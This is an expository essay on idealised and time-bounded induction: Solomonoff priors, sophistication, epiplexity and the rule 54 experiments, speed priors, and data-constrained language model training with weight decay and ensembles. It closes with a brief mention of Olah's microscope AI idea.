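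Keeping the fine hypotheses becomes useful when more data arrive. Suppose the true bias is 0.51, and one learner considers only the nine biases from 0.1 to 0.9 because they were adequate for 100 flips. It will keep predicting 0.5 and lose 289 bits over a million flips. The Solomonoff learner moves its weight towards 0.51 without revising its prior.

A simplicity prior can also make a learner confident of more digits than the data support. Suppose 3,333 of 10,000 coin flips are heads. The standard error is about 0.005, so the flips alone support only about two decimal places. But the hypothesis that the bias is exactly 1/3 has a short program, and the flips favour it by about 85 to 1 over an unknown bias with a flat prior. The learner may then become fairly confident that the bias is exactly 1/3. If it is really 0.3337, the learner will need millions of flips to discover the error.

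The failure of the Jeffreys prior with 26 decay rates shows that averaging over fine hypotheses is safe only if their weights are reasonable. Solomonoff induction is partly protected because the single-rate model has a short program and its own share of the weight. If the 26-rate models predict badly on average, the single-rate model eventually outweighs them, after a delay that depends on the universal machine.

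### Separating structure from noise

A mixture predicts without ever saying which features of the data are regular and which are accidental. Kolmogorov proposed a way to draw that line for a single string x, with no limit on computing time. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Describing x in two parts takes K(S) bits to state the set and log2 |S| bits to pick out x, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the size of the smallest set available for a model of at most α bits:

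h_x(α) = min { log2 |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }

*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives the example of a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros. Here each half has 1,000 bits. The model lengths in the table are made up, but realistic in proportion.

| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 bits | 30 | 2,000 | 2,030 |
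| Those whose second half is all zeros | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| The same, with the first 500 bits also given | 540 | 500 | 1,040 |
| This string alone | 1,040 | 0 | 1,040 |

With a 30-bit model, the structure function is 2,000 bits. Ten more bits are enough to specify that the second half is all zeros, which lowers the function to 1,000. After that, each bit added to the model shortens the second part of the description by only one bit, because it moves a random bit from that part into the model.

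The last three models reach the shortest possible total, which is about K(x). Sophistication is the length of the shortest model that does so, here 40 bits. The other 1,000 bits are noise. A string of 2,000 coin flips has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than this one, but its sophistication is only about 30 bits, because "all strings of 2,000 bits" is the shortest model that reaches its shortest possible total.

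Sophistication therefore selects a coarse description without anyone deciding what to ignore. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) contrasts it with measures that first smooth the data, which require someone to choose a smoothing method. But the selection can be fragile. According to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), letting the total description length exceed the minimum by a few multiples of the logarithm of the string's length can reduce the sophistication from nearly the full length of the string to almost nothing. The ½ log2 n bits that describe a coin's bias fall within that margin, so sophistication is not precise enough to measure how finely the data determine the bias.

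Highly sophisticated strings are also hard to find. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if a simple random process produces a string, the process is very probably a good model of it, so coin flips and similar experiments almost never produce a highly sophisticated string. Mathematicians can prove that such strings exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that no proof can show that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant.

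It adds that many seemingly complex objects count as simple under this definition, because it sets no limit on how long a program may run. The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a short program prints them all. A learner with unlimited compute can treat the digits as almost entirely regular, while a learner with too little time to run the program may have to treat every digit as random.

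## Why a short program need not use coarse concepts

A program's length does not determine how coarse its concepts are, so a short program can keep track of every detail. A coarse description can be very long, and a learner with too little computing time may have to use one in place of a short, exact rule. Too little time can also make regular data, such as the digits of π, look random.

### Short rules and long catalogues

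John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and dies otherwise. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A rule of this kind determines a cell's next state from its current state and its number of live neighbours, which ranges from 0 to 8. That makes 18 cases, so 18 bits, one for each case, are enough to specify Conway's rule.

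The patterns that appear on the board take much longer to describe than the rule. Some blocks of cells never change, some patterns blink, and small patterns called gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone who spots a lone glider can predict its position four million steps later without running the rule. But gliders also hit blocks, blinkers and each other, and the outcome depends on the exact angle and timing. A catalogue of these outcomes needs an entry for each case, so it is soon far longer than the rule's 18 bits. It is also coarse, because a phrase like "a glider is heading for a block" fits many different boards.

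A learner with unlimited compute that knows the whole board can run the rule. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a million steps take 10^12 cell updates, and the learner then knows the state of every cell. Looking for gliders in the results would not improve its predictions. Its program is very short but not coarse, since it treats two boards that differ in one cell as different states.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's *Setting the Demons Loose* explains that a process is "computationally irreducible", in Stephen Wolfram's term, if no other calculation reaches its result faster than the original rule. An unbounded learner can run such a rule to the end, so it doesn't have to approximate the way a learner without enough time would.

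### Structure for a learner with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a way to measure how much structure a learner can find within a given time limit. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and finishes within T steps. Among these, choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with that program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the chosen program. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to this learner. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) calls the minimum of the sum the time-bounded minimum description length. It is a two-part code like those in the previous section, but with a time limit, which sophistication lacks.

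A time limit can make data look more random. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string, for example 128 bits into a million. If the generator is secure, no learner that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can tell the output from coin flips. To such a learner, the string has almost a million bits of entropy and hardly any structure. An unbounded learner can try all 2^128 seeds, so to it only the seed's 128 bits are random. Cryptographers believe secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

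A time limit can also increase how much structure there is to learn. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, and Shannon's program for perfect play is not much longer. AlphaZero cannot search to the end of the game. It reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and its neural network stores what it learned in tens of millions of parameters.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses this second effect to define emergence. Suppose two learners have different time limits, but both can apply a rule at least once. Their best programs for a single step are about equally long, but over many steps the learner with more time can still repeat the rule, while the other needs a catalogue of patterns. The rule produces emergence if the difference between their program lengths for many steps grows without limit as the board gets larger. The paper presents the Game of Life as a likely example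 but does not prove that it is one. A proof would probably be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

### The rule 54 experiment

The paper tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. Under rule 54, a cell switches its state if at least one neighbour is 1, and otherwise stays the same.

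In a first comparison, the researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the networks quickly learned in full, and the epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the output was all noise to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, so the length of a rule doesn't determine how much structure a learner with limited time will find in its output.

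In the main experiment, networks had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54. Some had to produce the final row directly, while others first produced intermediate rows, in up to 16 stages of four steps each. The researchers varied network size and training length. For each compute budget, they looked for the combination that gave the shortest two-part description of a test set of 100 million tokens (the symbols a transformer reads and writes).

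They could not use the number of weights as the program length, because a network's weights usually take up far more space than the information it has learned. Instead they estimated how many bits it would take to reproduce the training. A teacher network learned from the real data, and a student network learned from examples that the teacher generated. The number of bits needed for each example is roughly the relative entropy between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so an example needs few bits if the student already predicts much the same as the teacher. The total number of bits is the estimated length of the student's program.

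At low budgets, the direct networks gave the shortest descriptions. As compute increased, their predictions improved and their epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the 16-stage networks did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell abruptly. Networks with two, four or eight stages never had an advantage, probably because the extra rows added more than they saved.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains the rise and fall in terms of gliders, which are moving patterns. A direct network cannot apply the rule 64 times, so it has to learn about more and more kinds of gliders and their collisions. A 16-stage network with enough compute can work through the steps and needs only the short rule. This explanation fits the results, but epiplexity measures only how much a network has learned, so the claim that the direct network learns about gliders is an inference.

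The researchers also trained the 16-stage networks on the correct intermediate rows, which the direct networks never saw, although they counted the compute needed to produce these rows. The experiment therefore shows that the step-by-step solution does better once a network has enough compute for it and has been taught the steps, but not that a network would discover the steps from the first and last rows alone.

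The paper calls this case unusual. With natural data and realistic amounts of compute, it says, more compute should reveal more structure. A much shorter program might exist for natural data too, such as a simulation of the basic laws of physics, but the paper suggests that running it would take more computation than any physical observer could have. The unbounded learner has enough computation, but a simulation also needs a starting state.

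### What happens when the starting state is unknown

Suppose a learner sees only a window of 101 by 101 cells on a large Life board. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the window determines the state of its central cell for the next 50 steps. The central cell's state after 100 steps depends on a block of 201 by 201 cells, and the learner has seen only 10,201 of those 40,401 cells. A learner with unlimited compute can run the rule for all 2^30,200 ways of filling in the unseen cells and take a weighted average. The result is still a probability, and more computation cannot make it more certain.

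We can calculate exactly what the learner loses for a simpler rule, the doubling map, written x → 2x mod 1. The map doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the binary point. For example, 0.1011 becomes 0.011.

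Suppose the learner knows this rule and the first 20 binary digits of x, and the remaining digits are fair coin flips. Each step uses up one known digit.

| Steps ahead | Known digits of x at that time | Width of the range containing x | Number of different forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 5 | 1/32 | 32 |
| 19 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

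After 19 steps, the learner can still predict whether x is above or below one half. From step 20 on, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the first 20 digits were. The learner can then predict only the long-run distribution. For almost every starting point, x spends a quarter of its time below 0.25, a tenth below 0.1, and so on.

The last column shows how coarse a summary of the data can be without making the forecast worse. There are 1,048,576 possible records of 20 digits. For a forecast 15 steps ahead, only the last five digits matter, so the records fall into 32 groups and the learner can treat all the records in a group as the same. For a forecast 20 or more steps ahead, it can treat all the records as the same. An unbounded learner has enough memory to keep all 20 digits, but keeping them all doesn't improve these forecasts.

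More precise measurements would help, but only slowly, and a faster computer would not help at all. Each additional digit lets the learner predict one more step, so predicting 1,000 steps ahead would require knowing x to about one part in 10^301.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports a similar result for the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Small errors in this system grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, the natural time unit of a chaotic system. This uses up about 1.44 bits of information about the starting state per Lyapunov time, or about 43 bits over 30 Lyapunov times. A transformer given the starting state to 10 bits of precision predicted the state 30 Lyapunov times later almost no better than it did without the starting state. But it did learn the long-run distribution, which is shaped like a butterfly. If the 10 bits are a rounded version of the true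 starting state, a learner with unlimited compute would also have too little information to predict the later state.

### Starting states with short descriptions

The 20-step limit depends on assuming that the unknown digits are coin flips. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this. It also considers programs that print the known digits and continue them by some rule.

Suppose x starts at 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary. In the earlier examples, the program for the alternating sequence had 15 bits, and the program that copies random input had four. After 20 digits, the copying program has a weight of 2^−24 and the alternating program still has 2^−15, so the odds are 512 to 1 that the alternation continues. The alternating program also generates the digits the learner hasn't seen, so the learner can predict with some confidence that x will be 1/3 after 1,000 steps and 2/3 after 1,001.

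A starting value with a longer description takes more data to recognise. Suppose x starts at π − 3 and the shortest program for its digits is 60 bits long. After 20 digits, the copying program still has 2^36 (about 69 billion) times the weight of the program for π, so the learner can't predict past step 20. The two programs have equal weight after 56 digits, and after 76 the program for π has about a million times more.

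*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) uses the second billion bits of π as an example. If the learner's record began there, the program would also have to specify the starting position. In the self-delimiting code from the first section, the number one billion takes 41 bits, so the programs would be equally long at about 97 digits instead of 56. Schmidhuber adds that gaps in the data can also hide a pattern. The rule behind 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 is obvious, but less so to someone who has seen only 7, 19, 54 and 57.

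Pseudorandom digits show the difference between lacking data and lacking computing time. Suppose the digits of x come from a secure generator with a 1,000-bit program and a 128-bit seed. After 20 digits, no learner can predict the next ones. After 2,000, a learner with unlimited compute has enough data to identify the generator and seed and predict every later digit. A learner with a realistic computer still could not tell the digits from coin flips.

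These exceptions are rare if the starting state is random, because random strings almost never have much shorter programs. They would matter more if the universe had simple laws, a simple beginning and no true randomness, because one short program would then produce its entire history. But, as with the falling apple, the learner would also have to locate its own observations in that history, and a short record may match very many places where different observations come next. The learner has to average over these places until it has enough data to tell them apart.

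### Priors that penalise running time

Solomonoff induction prefers the 18-bit rule of the Game of Life to a catalogue partly because it ignores running time. Some researchers have proposed priors that take it into account. Levin defined a measure of complexity, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2 time(p) : p prints x }

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turns this into a prior that gives each program a weight of 2^−length divided by its running time. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. Suppose a 100-bit program takes 2^40 steps to print the data, and a 120-bit program takes 2^10. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program about a million times the weight of the longer one. With the division by running time, the faster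 program gets 1,024 times the weight of the slower one.

Even so, such a prior gives little reason to use coarse concepts. In the Life example, running the rule took 10^12 cell updates, or about 2^40. Any program that prints the final board has to write a million cells, which takes at least about 2^20 steps. A catalogue of gliders can therefore cut the running time by a factor of at most about 2^20, which offsets 20 bits of program length. If the catalogue adds more than 20 bits to the program, the plain rule still has more weight. Epiplexity favours the catalogue only because it excludes every program that exceeds the time limit, however short the program is.

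Filan and colleagues show that their prior predicts well if the data come from a reasonably fast process. If a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n observations, then after a million observations the learner's total loss is at most 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff induction. For random processes, the learner also does nearly as well as a predictor that knows the true probabilities, if a program can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time. But the prior is not computable in polynomial time. If it were, Putnam's construction would give a polynomial-time sequence on which the learner was always wrong, which would violate the loss bound.

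Schmidhuber's original speed prior also divides by the running time, but it penalizes length more harshly, with a weight of about 4^−length instead of 2^−length. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2000), a reader objected that this makes a random n-bit string much less likely than necessary, about 2^−2n instead of 2^−n. The reply was that every prior under discussion gives a vanishing probability to a truly random universe, and that the speed prior only adds that whatever produces the apparent randomness must be fast.

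The reply doesn't remove the problem for prediction. Filan and colleagues encountered the same factor when they tried to prove that Schmidhuber's prior can learn processes that involve chance. For coin flips, their bound on the extra loss grows by about one bit per flip, so the bound guarantees nothing. They proved good performance only for deterministic sequences and did not settle the general case.

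Schmidhuber's reasons for the speed prior are about the world, not about saving the learner's time. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a hypothetical "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe by the most efficient method. This programmer would have limited resources, so a universe that takes longer to compute is less likely to exist. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber also points out that computers produce most of their files within microseconds and that very few take days. This is good evidence about the computers people pay to run, but weaker evidence about the laws of physics, unless something with similarly limited resources computes them.

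Based on the prior, Schmidhuber expects apparently random events, such as the moment when a neutron decays, to follow a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists could in principle discover. Under the prior, the chance that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^−n, unless its early states were much harder to compute than its later ones. In the lecture, Schmidhuber also predicts that large-scale quantum computers for tasks such as breaking codes will not work well, because they would require too much computation from the universe.

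This last prediction shows why the choice of prior matters. The best known methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer generally take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A full description of 300 particles with two states each requires 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists still accept quantum mechanics because its predictions are so accurate. If nature doesn't run on an ordinary computer, a law may be true no matter how long such a computer would take to simulate it.

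A time penalty can keep a learner from discovering a slow law. Suppose the true law is 100 bits long, but computing the first n observations takes 2^n steps. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, the law's weight after n observations is 2^−(100+n). The four-bit program that copies random input needs about n steps, so its weight is 2^−(4+n)/n. The copying program has more weight until n reaches 2^96, so the learner treats the data mainly as coin flips for longer than any record could last. Solomonoff induction would make at most 100 errors on the same data.

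The penalty also depends on the type of machine. A quantum computer could simulate many quantum systems efficiently, so the same laws would count as slow on a classical computer but fast on a quantum one. Filan and colleagues assume that their universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine with only a polynomial increase in running time, but that assumption doesn't cover quantum machines. An unbounded learner doesn't need to save computing time, so it should penalise slow laws only if it has some reason to think that the world itself has limited computing time.

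## Neural networks trained with fixed data and growing compute

Nobody can build a learner with unlimited compute, but language models are getting closer to that situation because the compute used to train them grows much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that training compute quadruples every year while the text on the web grows by 3%. They asked how to train the best possible model with fixed data and unlimited compute.

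### More passes and larger networks

They trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the log loss per token, in natural-log units, on text held back from training. The two obvious ways to use more compute on the same text are to train on it for more passes and to give the network more parameters.

Training for more passes and using larger networks both eventually led to overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training text and predicts new text worse. With 300 million parameters, the loss on new text fell over the first passes and then rose. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers tuned the number of passes for each size. The best loss was 3.75, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.4% for the actual next token.

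Weight decay counteracts overfitting by shrinking every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps improving the fit. The usual strength is 0.1, a default that goes back to the language model GPT-3. Kim and colleagues got the best results with 0.8 for the network with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the default, for the two largest. At the learning rate they used for those two, this shrinks each parameter by up to 0.32% per step, compared with 0.01% at the default.

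With weight decay tuned in this way, larger networks were always better. Their losses closely followed the formula

3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions, so an infinitely large network would reach 3.43. The formula gives 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters, which means that the extrapolation adds only 0.04. Three fitted numbers and four network sizes leave little room to test the formula, but the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 between training runs with different random seeds.

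Other researchers have found the default too weak for repeated data. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a strength of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting in ordinary language models and that results improved up to 0.5, the highest value in its comparison. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that larger models overfit faster on repeated text and that a strength of 1.0 removes about 70% of the overfitting.

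### Averaging many networks

Compute can also go into training several networks separately and combining their predictions. The networks in such an ensemble train on the same text, but in different orders and from different random starting parameters. Kim and colleagues averaged the networks' logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each already beat 3.43, the estimate for an infinitely large single network.

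| Recipe | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard: repeated passes, tuned size | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one ever larger network | 3.43 |
| Ever more networks of 300 million parameters, with the best settings for one network | 3.34 |
| The same, with the best settings for an ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger networks | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That estimate extrapolates twice, first to infinitely many networks and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, and it matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The estimated advantage stayed above fivefold in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

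The best ensembles used more passes and less weight decay than the best single networks, so each member overfitted more. This makes sense because averaging logits takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two ensemble members assign the actual one probabilities of 80% and 20%. The geometric mean is 40% for each token, which rescales to 50%. The members' losses are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, an average of 1.32, while the ensemble's loss is only 1 bit. If both members had assigned the actual token 40%, the ensemble's loss would have equaled their average loss of 1.32 bits.

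The geometric means never add up to more than 1, so the ensemble's loss on a token never exceeds the average of its members' losses. Any improvement over that average comes entirely from disagreement among the members. Members that overfit in different ways can therefore make a better ensemble than members that are individually better but more alike. Kim and colleagues suggest, based on earlier theoretical work, that separately trained networks pick up different features of the data.

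*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) mentions earlier doubts about whether ensembles are the best use of limited compute. Those doubts don't apply when compute is unlimited.

The final model can be small. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks had a loss of 3.32. The researchers used it to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter network on this text together with the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of the same size trained on the original text alone. A network of this size can therefore make the better predictions, but ordinary training on the original text did not produce them.

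### How this differs from the ideal predictor

These results resemble Solomonoff induction in two ways. First, a network that can represent more solutions depends more on a preference among them, and the larger networks needed stronger weight decay. Second, combining many solutions predicted better than choosing one, as in Grünwald's comparison of mixtures and two-part codes.

But weight decay penalises the size of a parameter, not the length of its description. The number 2 has a shorter description than 0.3718, yet weight decay penalises it more. Halving every parameter saves no storage, because in the usual number format it only lowers each exponent by one. The benefit of weight decay also depends on the task. When Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text, weight decay did not help, but ensembles did. An ensemble of eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens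 averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens.

An ensemble also differs from a Bayesian mixture in that its members keep equal weights, however well they have predicted. Averaging logits instead of probabilities loses the dominance property as well. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one member gives the actual token a probability of 90% while the other gives it 0.01%. An equal mixture gives it 45%, so its log loss is one bit higher than the better member's. Averaging the logits gives it only 3%, so the log loss is almost five bits higher than the better member's.

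Kim and colleagues also chose the strength of weight decay by checking which networks did best on held-out text, so part of the preference came from that additional data rather than from a prior.

A loss below 3.17 is possible with 200 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) shows that the best attainable loss also depends substantially on the batch size, the number of examples a network processes between adjustments. It adds that the best settings can require so many consecutive adjustments that training would take too long in practice. Its networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens of text, so these results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

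The fitted curves suggest that the choice of recipe matters less as data accumulate. With unlimited text, the standard recipe, the single network with strong weight decay and the joint recipe would all approach losses between 1.89 and 1.96. In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal machine also matters less as data accumulate.

### The rules that random networks compute

Researchers add weight decay, but networks are biased toward some solutions even before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using rules that give a yes or no answer for each of 128 inputs, as in the earlier no-free-lunch example. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Some simple rules appeared repeatedly. If all 2^128 rules had been equally likely,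 almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

The researchers measured a rule's complexity, K, by writing its 128 answers as a string and applying a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^−K.

They then tested whether this bias helps networks learn. They weakened the bias in some networks by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, then trained both kinds of network on the right answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 rules that fitted the training answers did no better than chance. When the target was very complex, all three learners did badly.

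Even with the weaker bias, the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule. This was not enough because the number of rules also grows exponentially with complexity.

Suppose the target rule has a complexity of 20 bits. Most rules have a complexity of about 128 bits, and about 2^64 of those fit the 64 training answers. If a rule of complexity K has weight 2^−K, the target's weight is 2^−20. The complex rules that fit have a combined weight of 2^64 × 2^−128, or 2^−64, so the target outweighs them by a factor of about 2^44. If the weight is instead 2^(−K/2), the target's weight is 2^−10, but the complex rules have a combined weight of 2^64 × 2^−64, or 1. Together they outweigh the target by about a thousand to one, even though the target has about 2^54 times the weight of each one.

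Sterkenburg agrees that the match with a compression measure is interesting, but doubts that Solomonoff induction helps explain it. Mingard and colleagues had pointed to a "qualitative similarity", since both methods include all hypotheses and strongly prefer simple ones. Sterkenburg replies that every predictor prefers whatever is short in some code, and that these networks' particular bias matches one type of compression. On this view, measuring that bias "can only be a starting point", because researchers still have to explain which kinds of data it suits.

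The objection about codes is weaker here than in the abstract. Nobody designed Lempel-Ziv compression to match neural networks, and weakening the bias made learning worse, so the bias explains part of why the networks learn well. But Sterkenburg is right that the bias isn't universal. Lempel-Ziv compression finds hardly any repetition in the first 128 binary digits of π, so a rule with those answers counts as complex, even though a short program can generate them. The experiment also doesn't explain why so many real tasks are simple by this measure.

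### A ceiling on the structure in a dataset

Even with a suitable bias and unlimited compute, a network can learn only so much from a fixed amount of text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimates this limit from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many trained networks. A common form is

loss = F + (N0/N)^a + (D0/D)^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. F is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, and N0, D0, a and b are fitted constants. As compute grows, the network can become so large that the term with N vanishes.

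A dataset's epiplexity is the amount of structure in it, measured as the length of the model in the shortest two-part description of the data. Suppose the dataset has D tokens and the network trains on T tokens from the same source. The network's loss on each new training token is somewhat higher than its loss at the end of training. The sum of these differences estimates how much information the network has absorbed.

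Training on one more token lengthens the model's description by about b(D0/T)^b. It also lowers the loss on every token of the dataset, which shortens the encoded data by D/T times that amount. More training therefore shortens the total description until the model has trained on as many tokens as the dataset contains (T = D), and lengthens it after that.

We can now add up the differences. At token u, the loss exceeds the final loss by (D0/u)^b − (D0/D)^b. Integrating from 0 to D gives

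D0^b · D^(1−b) / (1−b) − D0^b · D^(1−b) = (b/(1−b)) · D0^b · D^(1−b)

The estimated structure stops growing at this level, however much compute the learner has. Because the exponent 1 − b is less than 1, ten times the data yields less than ten times the structure.

A widely used scaling law for language models has b = 0.28. If we also suppose that D0 is 2 billion and measure losses in bits, we get these figures for unlimited compute:

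| Tokens in the dataset | Extracted structure | Structure per token | Loss above F, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.47 billion bits | 0.47 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 10 billion | 2.48 billion bits | 0.25 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 100 billion | 13.0 billion bits | 0.13 bits | 0.33 bits |

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the structure by 10^0.72, or about 5.2. The exponents Kim and colleagues found, between 0.23 and 0.24, would give a factor of about 5.8. The last column shows the loss that only more data could remove.

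Little of the information in a dataset is structure in this sense. In an experiment with limited compute and networks of up to 160 million parameters, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimates that over 99% of the information in a collection of small images was random to the network, which could not predict details such as exact pixel values. Text contained more structure than images or records of chess games.

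The ceiling is a rough estimate because it comes from adding up differences in loss, a heuristic that usually gives a figure several times higher than the more careful teacher-and-student method used in the rule 54 experiment. The formula also assumes that every training token is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical scaling laws do not distinguish between new and repeated tokens, so they don't directly describe networks trained repeatedly on the same text.

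The estimate also depends on the learner. If a better training method reached the same losses with a fifth of the data, D0 would be five times smaller and the estimated structure would fall by about 36%. The better method would appear to extract less structure because its loss falls sooner. The formula therefore gives a ceiling only for networks that learn at a particular rate.

Solomonoff induction could eventually do much better. Over 100 billion tokens, the network in the table would accumulate about 46 billion bits of loss above F, and this total would keep growing with more text. Suppose that a process with a one-billion-bit program produced the text, and that F is the average loss of someone who knows the process. The regret bound then limits the expected excess loss of Solomonoff induction to about one billion bits, however long the text is. If a finite program produces the text, an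 unbounded learner must eventually learn faster than the scaling law predicts.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that its next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Their proof relies on a language model's ability to compress text. Arithmetic coding turns the model's predictions into a code about as long as its total log loss on the text. Together, the code, the model and a decoder form a program that prints the text.

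Wan and Mei add up the weights of all such programs for a text x. Each program contains a different random seed, which is used to generate what the model writes after x. These programs are among those that define M(x), so their total weight cannot exceed M(x). Training lowers the loss, which shortens the code and brings the total closer to M(x).

The proof treats the model's parameters as part of the universal machine, so it does not count them. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, this leaves out 112 billion bits. The theory allows such a machine, but it also allowed the earlier machine on which the exception to the alternating sequence had a one-bit program.

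A larger problem is that the same construction works for a predictor that learns nothing. A program can store the text uncompressed and continue it with coin flips. Such programs are also part of the sum that defines M(x), and their total is below M(x), but they give even odds on every new bit. Being part of the sum therefore doesn't make a predictor a good approximation. Lower bounds on M also constrain its predictions only weakly, for the same reason that the running totals in the first section gave unreliable estimates of them.

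Wan and Mei also make an accounting mistake. They add two bits to the code for every token, so the total for their programs shrinks by a factor of 4 per token relative to the language model's own probability. After 100 tokens, it is 2^200 times too small, whereas dominance keeps M within a fixed factor of the model's probability. Arithmetic coding easily fixes this, because it needs only about two extra bits for the whole text, but it doesn't resolve the other objections.

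Wan and Mei also tested a practical consequence of their theory. They gave language models a few worked examples before asking them to classify texts, such as messages that might be spam. Examples helped more when the model had been less confident of the right answer. This result is useful but is weak evidence for the theory, since almost any account of learning implies that a model gains more from examples it finds difficult.

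Small tasks provide better evidence, because researchers can calculate the ideal prediction and compare a network's prediction with it. In an experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, networks saw a row of 32 cells with the first few missing and had to predict the row that rule 30 produces four steps later. If h cells are missing, there are 2^h ways to fill them in, and the lowest possible loss is h bits. The networks reached this loss, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the networks tried every possibility and eliminated those that conflicted with the cells already revealed, much as Bayes' rule does.

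In another experiment, a random table gave the probability that each of eight symbols would follow another. The networks received part of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from earlier symbols in the sequence, and they again reached the lowest loss theoretically possible. In both experiments, the networks predicted about as well as an exact Bayesian learner that knew the type of problem in advance. They had trained on many examples of that one type, whereas Solomonoff induction starts without training and must consider every program.

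## Whether a far more capable learner would share human concepts

A network can predict as well as an exact Bayesian learner in a way that people cannot follow. In the rule 54 experiment, one kind of network apparently learned a catalogue of gliders, while another kind, given the same task, learned to apply a short rule repeatedly. Anyone who hopes to learn from a model's internal workings therefore needs to know what concepts it uses and whether people could understand them.

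### Using a model as a microscope

Chris Olah's proposal to treat a predictive model as a microscope on the world is called "microscope AI". Researchers would act on what they learned from the model, without ever deploying it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates the idea with Google Translate. Instead of just getting a translation, someone using the system as a microscope could access everything it has implicitly learned about the two languages. Olah thinks people could, with great effort, turn a network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel.

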